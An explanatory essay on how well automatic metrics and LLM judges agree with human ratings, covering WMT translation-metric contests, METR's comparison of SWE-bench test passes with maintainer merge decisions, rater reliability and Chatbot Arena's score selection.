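*Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest with very different winners for judging single translations and for judging whole systems. The contest compared 48 automatic raters on 16 language pairs, with about 20 translation systems for each pair. Nine of the raters were baselines, and 12 were general-purpose language models that the organisers prompted as judges with a standard template and no examples. Teams entered the rest. For 14 language pairs, annotators marked errors and then rated the translation on a slider from 0 to 100. For the other two, the number and severity of the marked errors determined the score.

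The organisers measured model-level agreement with soft pairwise accuracy, and item-level agreement with tie-calibrated accuracy, grouped by input. These are some of the averages over the 14 language pairs with reference translations. The numbers in brackets are ranks, which several raters can share:

| Rater | Method | Model level | Item level |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | LLM judge | 0.849 (1) | 0.489 (18) |
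| TASER-Ref | Reasoning model o3, with reference | 0.846 (1) | 0.549 (5) |
| Claude 4 | LLM judge | 0.833 (2) | 0.352 (31) |
| YiSi-1 | Similarity of meaning to the reference | 0.791 (4) | 0.558 (1) |
| chrF | Character sequences shared with the reference | 0.789 (4) | 0.554 (2) |
| BERTScore | Similarity of meaning to the reference | 0.770 (6) | 0.553 (3) |
| COMET-22 | Network trained on human ratings | 0.709 (9) | 0.539 (8) |
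| Translation-only sentinel | Sees no source or reference | 0.572 (16) | 0.494 (17) |
| Source-only sentinel | Sees no translation | 0.509 (19) | 0.193 (37) |

LLM judges led at model level, while metrics that predate them led at item level. At item level, the translation-only sentinel beat GPT-4.1 and the other 11 models that the organisers had prompted as judges, so Lavie and colleagues overstate when they write that the sentinels ranked low throughout. Either the prompted judges were poor at comparing translations of the same text or the test was unfair to them.

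The organisers were surprised that the older metrics did so well and could not fully explain it. They point out that a program had selected the source texts for difficulty, that the texts were paragraphs rather than sentences, so there were fewer per language pair, and that the languages and the quality of the translations varied more than in earlier years. They also tried replacing soft pairwise accuracy with the plain version, which hardly changed the scores. Leaving out translation systems that were probably tuned to metrics raised COMET-22's score from 0.709 to 0.770 but made little difference to the older metrics. Both checks concerned model-level agreement, so neither could explain the item-level results.

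Access to references is probably part of the explanation. YiSi-1, chrF and BERTScore compare each translation with a human one, whereas the 12 prompted judges saw no reference. TASER was entered with and without a reference, and the reference raised its item-level score from 0.499 to 0.549. In the two language pairs without references, where the older metrics could not be used, TASER-Ref came first at item level. The quality of the reference also matters. For YiSi-1, chrF and BERTScore, model-level agreement was about 0.15 lower in three language pairs with weak references than in five with strong ones.

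Ties may be another cause. The source-only sentinel ties every pair, so its score of 0.193 is the share of pairs that the annotators tied. A judge that gives many translations the same round number will therefore be wrong about most of the pairs it ties. Tie calibration cannot fix this, because it can create ties but not break them.

At WMT26 the organisers switched to PDP for the item level, and LLM judges led at both levels. In the official results that *Hy-MT3* reproduces for eight language pairs, Gemini 3.6 Flash scored 0.736 at item level and 0.924 at model level, against 0.601 and 0.890 for chrF. The judges were also newer, annotators saw three translations at a time, and, as WMT26 had announced, the references were corrected machine translations or synthetic texts instead of translations written from scratch. It is therefore unclear how much of the reversal is due to better judges.

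### Which level a user needs

A developer who wants to rank models needs a metric that agrees with human judgements at the model level. Based on the WMT25 figures, GPT-4.1 is a better choice than YiSi-1, regardless of their item-level scores.

Filtering means accepting or rejecting single outputs, for example to decide which translations can be published without a human check. It requires item-level agreement across texts as well as within them, because a filter applies one threshold to all texts. Suppose a metric gives the good and bad translations of an easy text 95 and 85, and those of a hard text 70 and 60. It orders both pairs correctly, but any threshold that accepts both good translations also accepts the bad translation of the easy text. Perrella, Proietti and colleagues observe in *Beyond Correlation* that correlation with human judgement gives little insight into how a metric will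 perform in uses such as filtering.

The WMT25 data allow a direct test because some systems translated into the wrong language, dialect or script, for instance by writing Serbian in Latin letters. Lavie and colleagues counted any translation with a human score below 10 as catastrophic. They chose the best threshold for each rater and calculated the rater's F1 score, which is high only if the rater catches most of these translations and raises few false alarms. For Serbian, Claude 4 scored 73%, chrF 17% and a second human annotator 86%. For Bhojpuri, the figures were 61%, 36% and 78%. On average over six languages, Claude 4 was the best automatic rater, although at item level it had ranked 31st and chrF 2nd.

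WMT26 made filtering a separate task, in which metrics label each translation as error-free or not. In *Pterodactyl*, Garland and Berger (2026) describe an entry for this task. They first looked for prompts that separated good translations from bad ones well across all possible thresholds. Among those, they preferred a prompt whose results changed little when the threshold moved, even if another did better at its best threshold. The annotation method was new, so the best threshold on old data might not be the best on the new data.

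For training, the most relevant evidence is agreement within inputs, since the metric is used to pick the better of several outputs for the same prompt. Deutsch and colleagues make a similar point about programs that generate many candidate translations and use a metric to choose one. A constant bonus for one model doesn't affect that choice, because all the candidates come from the same model and the bonus is added to every score. But those candidates are probably more alike than the outputs of 20 different systems, so an agreement figure from WMT may well overstate how often the metric would choose correctly.

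### Why thousands of rated items do not validate a model ranking

Researchers who have only a few models often report item-level agreement because it gives them many data points. Shimorina (2018), in *Human vs Automatic Metrics*, calculated both item-level and model-level agreement on the same data. Nine systems had each turned 223 sets of facts into text, and three crowd workers rated each of the 2,007 texts for accuracy of meaning, grammar and fluency. Shimorina compared these ratings with three automatic metrics, including BLEU and METEOR. At item level, all nine correlations between a metric and a human criterion were statistically significant, ranging from 0.49 to 0.73. At model level, only the correlation between METEOR and accuracy of meaning was significant.

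The model-level test had nine data points, one for each system. Rating ten times as many texts would have made the nine averages more precise but would not have added any data points. The 223 texts from one system don't count as 223 separate tests of the ranking, because any bonus the metric gives that system affects all of them. With just three models, a metric unrelated to quality has a one-in-six chance of ranking them correctly, however many outputs people have rated.

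## Ranking models correctly while misstating how good they are

A metric can rank every model correctly and still give scores that are far too high or too low. Pearson's r, rank correlations and pairwise accuracy cannot reveal this, because they stay the same if we add the same number to every metric score or multiply every score by the same positive number.

### Measuring errors in level

Suppose five models attempt the same tasks and people judge what percentage of each model's results are good enough to use. Three invented metrics estimate that percentage:

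| | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human judgement | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 | 60 |
| Shifted metric | 45 | 55 | 65 | 75 | 85 |
| Stretched metric | 0 | 20 | 40 | 60 | 80 |
| Noisy metric | 26 | 24 | 44 | 46 | 60 |

*Mean bias* is the average of the metric score minus the human score, so it is positive if the metric flatters the models. *Mean absolute error* is the average size of the same differences, ignoring their signs, so overestimates and underestimates cannot cancel. *Lin's concordance coefficient* measures absolute agreement on the same scale as a correlation:

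CCC = 2 × cov(h, m) / ( var(h) + var(m) + (h̄ − m̄)² )

Here h and m are the human and metric scores, cov and var are their covariance and variances, and h̄ and m̄ are their averages. The coefficient equals Pearson's r multiplied by a factor that falls below 1 when the two sets of scores differ in average or spread. The coefficient reaches 1 only if every metric score equals the matching human score.

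| | Pearson | Mean bias | Mean absolute error | Concordance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shifted metric | 1.00 | +25 | 25 | 0.39 |
| Stretched metric | 1.00 | 0 | 12 | 0.80 |
| Noisy metric | 0.95 | 0 | 4 | 0.95 |

Only the noisy metric gives percentages we could take at face value, even though it is the one metric that puts a pair of models in the wrong order. Mean bias is not enough by itself to judge a metric, since the stretched metric's errors average zero even though it gives model A no successes.

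A weakness of concordance is that it depends on how much the models differ. A metric that understates every score by 10 points has a concordance of 0.80 with the human scores above, but 0.94 if those scores run from 10 to 90 in steps of 20. An error in points is a better measure of how far off a score may be.

Medical researchers face the same problem when they ask whether a new instrument can replace an old one. *Statistical Methods Used to Test for Agreement of Medical Instruments*, a systematic review, found that 85% of studies of this question used the *limits of agreement* proposed by Bland and Altman. These limits are the mean difference plus or minus 1.96 standard deviations of the differences, and about 95% of the differences should fall between them. For the noisy metric they are about −10 and +10 points. Several earlier studies had reported correlations between 0.84 and 0.95 for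 ways of measuring prostate volume, but *Application of Bland-Altman Method in Comparing Transrectal and Transabdominal Ultrasonography* found that the volumes measured by two kinds of ultrasound did not agree well enough.

All these measures of level require both sets of scores to be in the same units. It makes no sense to call a BLEU score of 35 biased relative to a human rating of 3.5, because nobody claims the two numbers should match. Automatic scores can misstate how good a model is when they are pass rates, which people read as the share of tasks done properly, or when they come from LLM judges that use the same scale as human raters.

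### Level errors in LLM judges

*When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) reports both kinds of agreement for two small language models used as judges. LLaMA-3-8B had a Pearson correlation of 0.28 with the human ratings and Qwen2.5-7B had 0.34, with widely overlapping confidence intervals. Their mean absolute errors clearly differed, at 27.7 points for LLaMA and 18.6 for Qwen. LLaMA's mean bias was +23.0, so most of its error came from scoring too high. Qwen's mean bias was +9.5, about half its mean absolute error, so subtracting a constant would help it less.

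Much better judges can also fail a test of absolute agreement. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) tested 54 LLM judges, of which 36 had a correlation of at least 0.80 with people. It then calculated Cohen's kappa, which measures how often two raters give exactly the same score, corrected for the matches expected by chance. By this measure, only 27 of the 36 agreed with the human annotators about as closely as the annotators agreed with each other. Conversely, in *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (2026), an LLM judge was usually within one point of the experts' average on a five-point scale, but on some criteria nearly all the scores were so high that there was little to rank.

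The error may also vary from model to model. In an evaluation of 75 search systems, the ranking based on an LLM's relevance judgements had a Kendall correlation of 0.89 with the ranking based on people's. Yet *LLM-based relevance assessment still can't replace human relevance assessment* (2024) points to one system that scored 0.81 with the LLM's judgements and 0.63 with people's. Subtracting the LLM's average bias would not have corrected that system's score.

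### Code that passes the tests but that maintainers would reject

SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that OpenAI no longer recommends, contains 500 problems from open-source software projects. A model receives a description of a problem and the project's code, writes a change, and succeeds if the changed code passes a set of automatic tests. In a real project, the change must also satisfy a *maintainer*, who decides whether to *merge* it into the project's code. A score of 60% therefore does not necessarily mean that maintainers would merge the model's changes for 60% of such problems.

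METR, a research organisation that tests the abilities of AI models, made a first, small comparison of the two standards in its *Research Update* (2025). Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large projects, and 38% of the attempts passed tests written by the projects' own developers. METR's staff then reviewed 15 of the resulting changes for correctness, documentation, formatting, code quality and the adequacy of the model's own tests. They judged none ready to merge. By their rough estimate, the changes that passed the developers' tests needed another 26 minutes of work on average, about a third of the time the original developers spent on a whole task.

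The finding that reviewers accepted none of the 15 changes is less conclusive than it sounds, because only four of the 15 had passed the tests. Even if reviewers accepted 40% of passing changes, they would reject four in a row about 13% of the time. The two projects also had unusually strict standards, and the reviewers were not the projects' maintainers.

In March 2026 Parker Whitfill, Cheryl Wu, Joel Becker and Nate Rush of METR published a larger study with real maintainers. Four maintainers of three projects (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) reviewed 296 changes that five models had written for 95 SWE-bench Verified problems. The models were GPT-5 and four versions of Claude, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude 4.5 Sonnet. Of the changes, 265 had passed the tests. The researchers used the other 31, which had failed, to check whether the tests were rejecting good work. This happened for only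 one of 27 problems, so the main analysis assumes that maintainers would reject every change that failed.

Maintainers can disagree about good code, so the team also gave them 47 of the original human fixes without saying that humans had written them. The projects had merged all of these fixes, but the maintainers now accepted only 68%. METR divides the models' merge rates by this human baseline, so a model with a merge rate of 34% gets an adjusted rate of 50%. Test scores need no adjustment because all the human fixes pass the tests.

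On average, the models' adjusted merge rates were 24.2 percentage points below their test scores (standard error 2.7), and their unadjusted rates were 34.9 points below. These gaps imply that the models passed the tests on about 58% of problems and produced a mergeable change on about 23%, or 33% after adjustment. METR says maintainers would reject roughly half of the changes that pass the tests, even allowing for noise in their decisions. Maintainers rejected some changes for poor style, but others for breaking other code or failing to solve the original problem.

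METR's error margins don't include the uncertainty in the baseline. With only 47 human fixes, the true acceptance rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 55% to 80%. The adjusted gap is therefore real, but it could be anywhere from about 16 to 29 points.

Prejudice against AI may also have distorted the results. METR did not tell the maintainers who had written each change, but concedes that they may have guessed from the style. In a survey on code review, *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) found that reviewers were less willing to accept AI-written changes than human ones even when both passed automatic checks. For changes that only reorganise code, 146 respondents rated the AI's version lower and 21 rated it higher. If METR's maintainers recognised many of the AI changes, this attitude may explain some of the gap.

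METR also estimated each model's *time horizon*, the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, at which the model succeeds half the time:

| Model | Horizon by tests | Horizon by maintainers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Claude 4 Opus | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |

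These estimates are rough because the benchmark's tasks don't vary much in length. METR is confident only that the tests greatly overstate the horizon.

The evidence on the speed of progress is weaker. Adjusted merge rates rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, but the standard error was 5.5. When METR included only models that were the best available at their release, the difference shrank to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. For scikit-learn alone, merge rates rose faster than test scores. Entropic Thoughts' *Are LLMs not getting better?*, a blog post, argues that merge rates had not improved for over a year, because a flat line predicted a left-out model's rate better than a rising line did. With only five models, a flat line can easily predict better just because it has no slope to estimate, so the result is poor evidence that progress had stopped.

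METR lists other limits. The study covers only part of one benchmark and one way of running the models, and its newest model dates from 2025. The maintainers reviewed old problems without their usual automatic checks, and may have recognised human fixes that their projects had already merged. METR also departed from normal practice by asking maintainers to overlook missing tests, which favoured the models.

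### Is the ranking all that matters?

Many machine learning researchers would reply that nobody should have taken the absolute scores seriously. Moritz Hardt's essay *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, published by the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, makes this case and calls rankings the main scientific export of benchmarks. The best evidence comes from ImageNet, a benchmark for classifying images. Koyejo's *Compass and certificate* recounts that when researchers tested models on a fresh set of images, accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points but the order of the models hardly changed. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) also concludes that ImageNet supports claims about rankings much better than claims about error rates, and that rankings are enough for tracking engineering progress.

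A metric can misstate how good two models are and still show which is better. If it overstates both scores by 25 points, the error cancels when we subtract one from the other. A buyer who has already decided to use one of the two models can safely ignore this error. But if the better model costs more, the buyer also needs to know how much better it is, and a metric that spreads scores too far apart would exaggerate the difference.

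The argument also depends on the ranking being right, which the ImageNet results don't establish for language models. Hardt notes that some models have seen more material resembling the test than others, which can distort their order. In METR's estimates, Claude 4.5 Sonnet ranks first on both the tests and the maintainers' judgements, but GPT-5 ranks second on the tests and joint last on the maintainers' judgements. Noise could explain some of this difference, though METR also found GPT-5 much weaker than the Claude models on code quality, which the tests don't measure.

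Forecasts need accurate scores as well as a correct ranking. Suppose someone extends the trend in time horizons to predict when models will complete day-long tasks. For Claude 4.5 Sonnet, the time horizon is about six times longer, or 2.6 doublings, when success is judged by tests instead of by maintainers. A commenter on *Claude Mythos system card preview*, a LessWrong post, gives METR's latest estimate of the doubling time as 4.3 months. If the ratio stayed constant, a forecast based on tests would be about 11 months too early for work that maintainers would accept. If the ratio were changing, the error would grow or shrink, and METR's data are not enough to tell which.

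Whether a model crosses a safety threshold depends on its absolute score, not its rank. In its February 2026 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.6, Anthropic used 45 of the harder SWE-bench Verified problems as a checkpoint for the ability to do software engineering autonomously. The threshold was an average of more than 22.5 solved problems, and the model solved 21.7. It did slightly better than Claude Opus 4.6, but we can't tell from that ranking whether either model should count as having the ability. If the tests had wrongly rejected the model's solutions to a single problem in every trial, correct scoring would have put it over the threshold. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise coding evaluations* warns that tests taken from real projects can be too strict in this way because they were written to check one particular change. Tests that are too strict can hide a danger, and lenient ones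 can exaggerate it. The result mattered little here because Anthropic released the model with the stricter safeguards anyway.

A claim that a model performs at human level needs a human score measured by the same standard. The original human fixes score 100% on SWE-bench Verified's tests by construction, while METR's maintainers accepted 68% of them. A model that passes 68% of the tests has therefore not matched the human merge rate. A merge rate below 68% also does not show that a model is less capable than a human developer. METR says it did not compare the two under equal conditions, since the models had one attempt and no feedback from reviewers, whereas developers usually revise their work after comments. It thinks better prompting could fix many of the problems the maintainers found, and does not claim that the models cannot write mergeable code.

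## How far the human ratings can be trusted

Human ratings contain errors too. In METR's study, for example, maintainers rejected some of the human fixes that their own projects had already merged. Random errors of this kind limit how closely any metric can appear to agree with people. Errors that raters share are more dangerous, because a metric that makes the same errors will look more accurate than it is.

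### How rater noise lowers a correlation

Suppose that each rating is the sum of a true score and a random error, where the true score is the average that an unlimited number of similar raters would give. The *reliability* of a set of ratings is the share of their variance that comes from the true scores. It is 1 if the raters make no random errors and 0 if the ratings are pure noise. Noise in either set of scores lowers the correlation between them:

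observed correlation = true correlation × √(human reliability × metric reliability)

This effect, known as *attenuation*, follows from Pearson's formula. The raters' random errors are unrelated to the metric's scores, so on average they don't change the numerator, but they widen the spread of the ratings, which is part of the denominator. With a human reliability of 0.6, the variance of the ratings is 1/0.6, or 1.67, times that of the true scores, and their standard deviation is 1.29 times as large. Even a metric that reproduced the true scores exactly could not be expected to correlate above 1/1.29, or 0.77, with these ratings. If the metric's own reliability were 0.8, the limit would be 0.69.

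Researchers can estimate the reliability of human ratings by splitting the raters into two groups. *Caption-Mediated Perceived-Safety Estimation for Pedestrian Routing* (2026) did this for ratings of how safe places look in images, dividing each image's raters at random into two halves and averaging each half's ratings. The two sets of averages correlated at r = 0.356. The full panel is more reliable because it is twice as large as either half, and the Spearman–Brown formula, 2r/(1 + r), gives it a reliability of 0.525. The automatic estimates correlated with the ratings at 0.26, or about 0.36 after correction for rater noise. A single rating had a reliability of only 0.138. With one rating per image, the same estimates would have shown a correlation of about 0.13, so about half of the reported correlation came from averaging several ratings per image.

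The corrected figure is only as accurate as the estimate of reliability. *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026), an audit of LLM judges that score work tasks, estimated the reliability of the human averages for each occupation at 0.093, which implies a maximum correlation of about 0.30. But the paper's interval for the split-half correlation runs from 0.010 to 0.087, so the maximum could be between 0.14 and 0.40. For averages over whole families of occupations, the estimated reliability was 0.731. Averages over many ratings usually contain less noise, so rater noise tends to lower item-level agreement more than model-level agreement.

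Reliability also does not reveal errors that raters share. If all raters give long answers too much credit, the two halves of the panel will agree on the inflated ratings, and the calculation will count the preference for length as part of the true score. A metric with the same preference will then look more accurate than it is.

### The human ceiling

The *human ceiling* is the agreement that a second group of human raters reaches with the first. The name is misleading, because a metric can exceed it without being perfect. Uto (2026), in *Has Automated Essay Scoring Reached Sufficient Accuracy?*, separates three figures that researchers often confuse. If one rater has a reliability of 0.6, the average of two has a reliability of 0.75, and the expected correlations are:

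| Comparison | Calculation | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| One rater with another | 0.6 | 0.60 |
| A third rater with the average of two | √(0.6 × 0.75) | 0.67 |
| A perfect metric with the average of two | √0.75 | 0.87 |

A metric with a correlation of 0.75 would do better than a third rater but still be well short of perfect. In Uto's simulations, two raters scored essays from 0 to 10 with random errors of about 2 points. Their agreement was 0.68 on a version of kappa that penalises large differences more. A program that knew the true scores reached 0.89 against the two raters' average.

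A perfect metric can correlate better with a panel's average rating than individual raters do with that average or with each other, and these gaps grow with the size of the panel. In *Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling* (2026), 80 raters scored the fluency of language learners. Pairs of raters had an average correlation of 0.39, and a single rater's correlation with the consensus of all 80 was 0.62, but a perfect metric could have reached 0.99 with that consensus. To say that a metric is as good as a person, researchers should therefore compare both with the same standard, because comparing the metric with an average and the person with another individual favours the metric.

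### Have translation metrics reached human parity?

Proietti, Perrella and Navigli (2025), in *Has Machine Translation Evaluation Achieved Human Parity?*, scored human raters as if they were metrics. They used WMT data in which several people had rated the same translations. For each data set, they took the scores from one group of raters as the standard and ranked the other groups alongside the metrics, using soft pairwise accuracy for whole models and tie-calibrated accuracy for single translations. The standard always came from MQM (Multidimensional Quality Metrics), in which experienced annotators mark each error and classify its type and severity. No rater could belong to two groups, because raters' agreement with themselves would have inflated the human results.

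They covered seven data sets from 2020 to 2024. These are some of the results for Chinese to English:

| Year | Rater | Model level | Item level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Second MQM group | 0.881 | 0.557 |
| 2020 | Third MQM group | 0.921 | 0.528 |
| 2020 | BLEURT-0.2, a trained metric | 0.726 | 0.506 |
| 2023 | Second MQM group | 0.952 | 0.529 |
| 2023 | Third MQM group | 0.955 | 0.517 |
| 2023 | GEMBA-MQM, an LLM judge | 0.932 | 0.528 |
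| 2023 | XCOMET-Ensemble, a trained metric | 0.912 | 0.546 |
| 2023 | People scoring from 0 to 100 | 0.863 | 0.394 |

In 2020 the MQM groups were clearly better than the best metric. By 2023 an LLM judge was statistically tied with them at model level, and a trained metric was ahead of them at item level. Across the data sets, raters who used a non-standard method often ranked below several metrics.

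Proietti and colleagues nevertheless think it is too early to claim parity. Among other things, they suspect that tie-calibrated accuracy favours raters whose scores can take many values, whereas people give round numbers. Dilanni and Deutsch's results support this suspicion, since their extra rounds of human annotation ranked higher under Pearson on differences. Some of the human ratings may also have been poor. In the 2023 English-to-German data, most of the human groups did not differ significantly from BLEU, although only 145 texts remained after the team separated the raters.

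The translations may also have been too easy to judge. In the 2024 English-to-Spanish data, the translation-only sentinel matched the human raters at model level and beat them at item level, even though reading the source should be a better guide to translation quality than fluency alone. A metric can also learn the habits of particular raters. Proietti and colleagues cite a metric that reached exceptionally high agreement with the standard because its developers had tuned it to the people who supplied that standard, an advantage that a second group of raters doesn't have.

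Newer evidence also shows that LLMs match human agreement most easily where human annotators agree least with each other. Almaghout, Federmann and Gao (2026), in *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation*, compared four LLMs with human annotators using Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement no better than chance, and negative for systematic disagreement. Across 44 combinations of language pair and subject area in the WMT25 data, Gemini 2.5 Flash agreed with people significantly better than people agreed with each other in 8 and significantly worse in 20. Nearly all the alphas, including the human ones, were below 0.667, the usual minimum for even tentative conclusions. In a separate test set, most of the LLMs exceeded human agreement on language pairs without English, where human agreement was lowest.

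The LLMs failed badly on Egyptian Arabic, where the annotators agreed most. About 60% of the translations were in Modern Standard Arabic, and the instructions said to give a translation in the wrong variety a zero. The annotators did so and reached an alpha above 0.90. The LLMs had the same instruction but gave these translations high scores, so their alpha with the annotators was negative.

### How noisy ratings can hide a metric's weaknesses

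Rater noise can also make a metric look equally good on familiar and unfamiliar material. Researchers develop most translation metrics on WMT data, which is largely news, literature and social media. Zouhar, Ding and colleagues (2024) reported in *Fine-Tuned Machine Translation Metrics Struggle in Unseen Domains* that fine-tuned metrics did worse on biomedical text. Schmidt, Wahle and colleagues (2026) object in *Who Watches the Watchmen?* that earlier comparisons changed the translation systems, the annotators or the rating method along with the domain, and any of these could have caused the difference.

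Six systems translated WMT news, documents from the European Medicines Agency, and log entries by shift workers in pharmaceutical and chemical plants. For each of the three target languages, the same annotators rated all three kinds of text. At item level, the metrics seemed to work at least as well on plant logs as on news. Their agreement with people stayed level or rose, in one case from 0.62 to 0.69, and at least one metric's agreement with people was always within about 0.05 of the agreement between two annotators.

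To reduce noise, Schmidt and colleagues averaged the scores of several annotators for German, the only language with four annotators for news and medical text. Agreement between two pairs of annotators was about 0.10 higher than between two individuals on both kinds of text. The metrics also agreed better with the average of four annotators than with a single annotator, but agreement rose from 0.54 to 0.60 on news and only from 0.50 to 0.53 on medical text. Rater noise had fallen by about the same amount in both, so the smaller gain suggests that the metrics were worse on medical text, though a difference of 0.03 between the gains is modest evidence. Averaging four metrics brought no meaningful gain, probably because they make similar mistakes.

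For the plant logs, the team compared average scores for groups of texts translated by the same system instead of scores for single texts. For single texts, the best metric was only about 0.04 below human agreement. With larger groups, human agreement approached 1.0 while the metrics stayed at about 0.8. Noise averages out, so the remaining gap is mostly bias towards or against particular systems.

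The bias was easy to identify in the German data. Annotators rated X-ALMA, an open-source system, well below DeepL and Microsoft's Azure translator on all three kinds of text. The trained metrics agreed with the annotators on news, but placed X-ALMA above DeepL on medical text. One of them, xCOMET, also marked far too many errors in the plant logs. It found 80% of the text that annotators had marked as wrong, but they had marked only 23% of the text it flagged.

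Six systems give only 15 pairs to order, so a single misjudged system can account for much of the gap. The team did not find the bias towards X-ALMA in Korean or Chinese, but the metrics still fell behind human agreement on the plant logs in all three languages. Schmidt and colleagues recommend comparing a metric with human agreement on the same material. Nothing would have seemed wrong from the metric's raw agreement figures alone.

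### Judges that agree with each other

Good agreement among LLM judges can't make up for weak agreement with people. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.4 analyse freedom-of-expression cases from the European Court of Human Rights using three prompts. One prompt gave little guidance, one included an expert's description of the court's four-step test, and one was based on the court's official guide. Three senior law students and three LLM judges scored how comprehensively the analyses covered each step.

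On comprehensiveness, agreement (alpha) was 0.41 among the LLM judges but only 0.09 among the students. But the judges' scores correlated weakly with the students' average, at 0.16 for Claude Opus 4.7, 0.24 for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 0.33 for GPT-5.5. Raina and colleagues conclude that the judges were reliable but not a valid substitute for people.

The first half of that conclusion is safer than the second. The students gave mostly 4s and 5s, and 87% of their scores were within one point of each other. When scores bunch together like this, even small disagreements produce a low alpha. Those disagreements also make the students' average a poor standard. If we treat 0.09 as a rough estimate of one student's reliability, the average of three has a reliability of about 0.23, and we would expect even a perfect judge to have a correlation of only 0.48 with it. GPT-5.5's 0.33 is about two-thirds of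 that. The judges and the students also ranked the three prompts in the same order, with almost the same gap between best and worst. The judges may therefore have been adequate for comparing prompts, although three prompts are too few to be sure.

*When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* is a cleaner example because its human ratings have almost no noise. Nine people scored 300 answers from 0 to 100, and their scores had an average pairwise correlation of 0.97. The two model judges were also consistent across three attempts, with LLaMA-3-8B giving the same score every time for 97% of the answers and Qwen2.5-7B for 92%. But both judges' scores correlated only weakly with the human scores, and because the people agreed so closely with each other, most of the disagreement must come from the judges. Scoring the answers again with the same judge, or with another that has similar faults, mainly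 shows how repeatable those faults are.

### How the choice of raters changes the verdict

Different kinds of raters can also reach different verdicts on the same outputs. Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021), in *Experts, Errors, and Context*, asked professional translators to mark the errors in translations from the best systems of the 2020 WMT contest, with the whole document in view. The professionals' ranking differed substantially from that of WMT's crowd workers, and only the professionals clearly preferred human translations to machine ones. Some automatic metrics matched the professionals better than the crowd workers did, so researchers who used the crowd as the standard would have marked these metrics down for correct scores.

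The choice of raters also affected an earlier debate about whether machine translation had become as good as human translation. A 2018 study found no significant difference, but its raters were bilingual crowd workers. *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human-Machine Parity in Language Translation* (2020) points out that the evidence in favour of using crowd workers came from evaluations of older, weaker systems. People who can spot a garbled sentence may not notice the subtler errors of a good system.

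Professional status is no guarantee of careful work, however. Popov, Negodin and colleagues (2026), in *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation*, collected new ratings of English-to-Russian translations from the 2024 WMT contest. One group consisted of 13 professional translators using a new rating method. Another consisted of in-house evaluators with strong English who used nearly the same method as WMT:

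| Raters | Median time per translation | Errors found per translation |
|---|---|---|
| WMT annotators | 34 seconds | 0.65 |
| In-house evaluators | 2.5 minutes | 3.34 |
| Professional translators | 6.3 minutes | 4.66 |

The first two rows matter most because changing the raters, and almost nothing about the method, multiplied the number of errors found by five. Some of the extra errors may be matters of taste, so finding more doesn't prove that a rater is better, but the new ratings also separated the translators much more clearly. There were eight translators, seven systems and one human. WMT's overall scores put seven of them in a single group with no significant differences, while the professionals' scores divided the eight into seven groups. The human translation moved from third place to first, and Unbabel's system fell from second to fourth.

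Changing the raters can make an unchanged metric look better. In SummEval, three experts and five crowd workers rated the same summaries. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (Cong, Hahn and colleagues, 2026) compared quality estimates based on these ratings with estimates from seven LLM judges. The Spearman correlation was 0.41 with all eight raters and 0.69 with the experts alone. If all the raters had been equally good, removing five of them would have made the human estimates noisier and lowered the correlation. The crowd workers must have been much less reliable than the experts, or judging something different.

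### Public votes as a standard

Chatbot Arena, the human standard for Arena-Hard and several other benchmarks, relies on votes from the public. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) criticises how the website selected models and published their scores. The paper combines data on about two million comparisons and examines 243 models from January 2024 to April 2025.

The most serious finding in "The Leaderboard Illusion" is that some companies could privately test many versions of a model on Chatbot Arena and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 versions in the month before it released Llama 4. Such selection inflates scores even if every vote is honest. If 27 equally good versions each receive a score with a standard error of 10 points, the highest score will be about 20 points too high on average. Chatbot Arena had also quietly retired 205 of the 243 models,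 which can make its ratings unreliable because they depend on which models have faced each other.

Access to data was unequal too. Google and OpenAI received an estimated 19.2% and 20.4% of all the data, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7%. Singh and colleagues tested whether this matters by training models with different shares of Chatbot Arena data. Raising the share from zero to 70% increased the win rate on Arena-Hard from 23.5% to 49.9%. Some of this gain may be a real improvement in answering the kinds of questions people ask. But Arena-Hard resembles Chatbot Arena, so a developer who tunes a model to Chatbot Arena will probably raise its score on both. The two could then still agree closely even if the model had not improved at anything else.

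Several of the paper's authors work at Cohere, which had submitted models to the website and believed the site showed them too rarely. They disclose this stake in the dispute, and it doesn't affect the statistical point about publishing the best of many scores. Researchers who use the ranking as a standard need to know how many versions each developer tested, as well as how many people voted.

### When competent raters disagree for good reasons

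When raters disagree on a matter of taste or interpretation, both may be right. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) analysed a data set in which annotators judged whether one statement follows from another, then reviewed the labels. They accepted a typical label about 90% of the time, and their disagreements reflected stable differences between individuals rather than random variation around a single right answer.

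The human ceiling, the rate at which two raters agree, means little when readers have different preferences. Suppose 60% of competent readers always prefer the freer of two translations and 40% always prefer the more literal one. Two readers chosen at random agree 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²). A metric that always scores the freer translation higher agrees with a random reader 60% of the time, which is above the human ceiling, and with the majority every time. But it is wrong for the same 40% of readers on every pair. Hiring more raters would only make the estimate of the majority's preference more certain.

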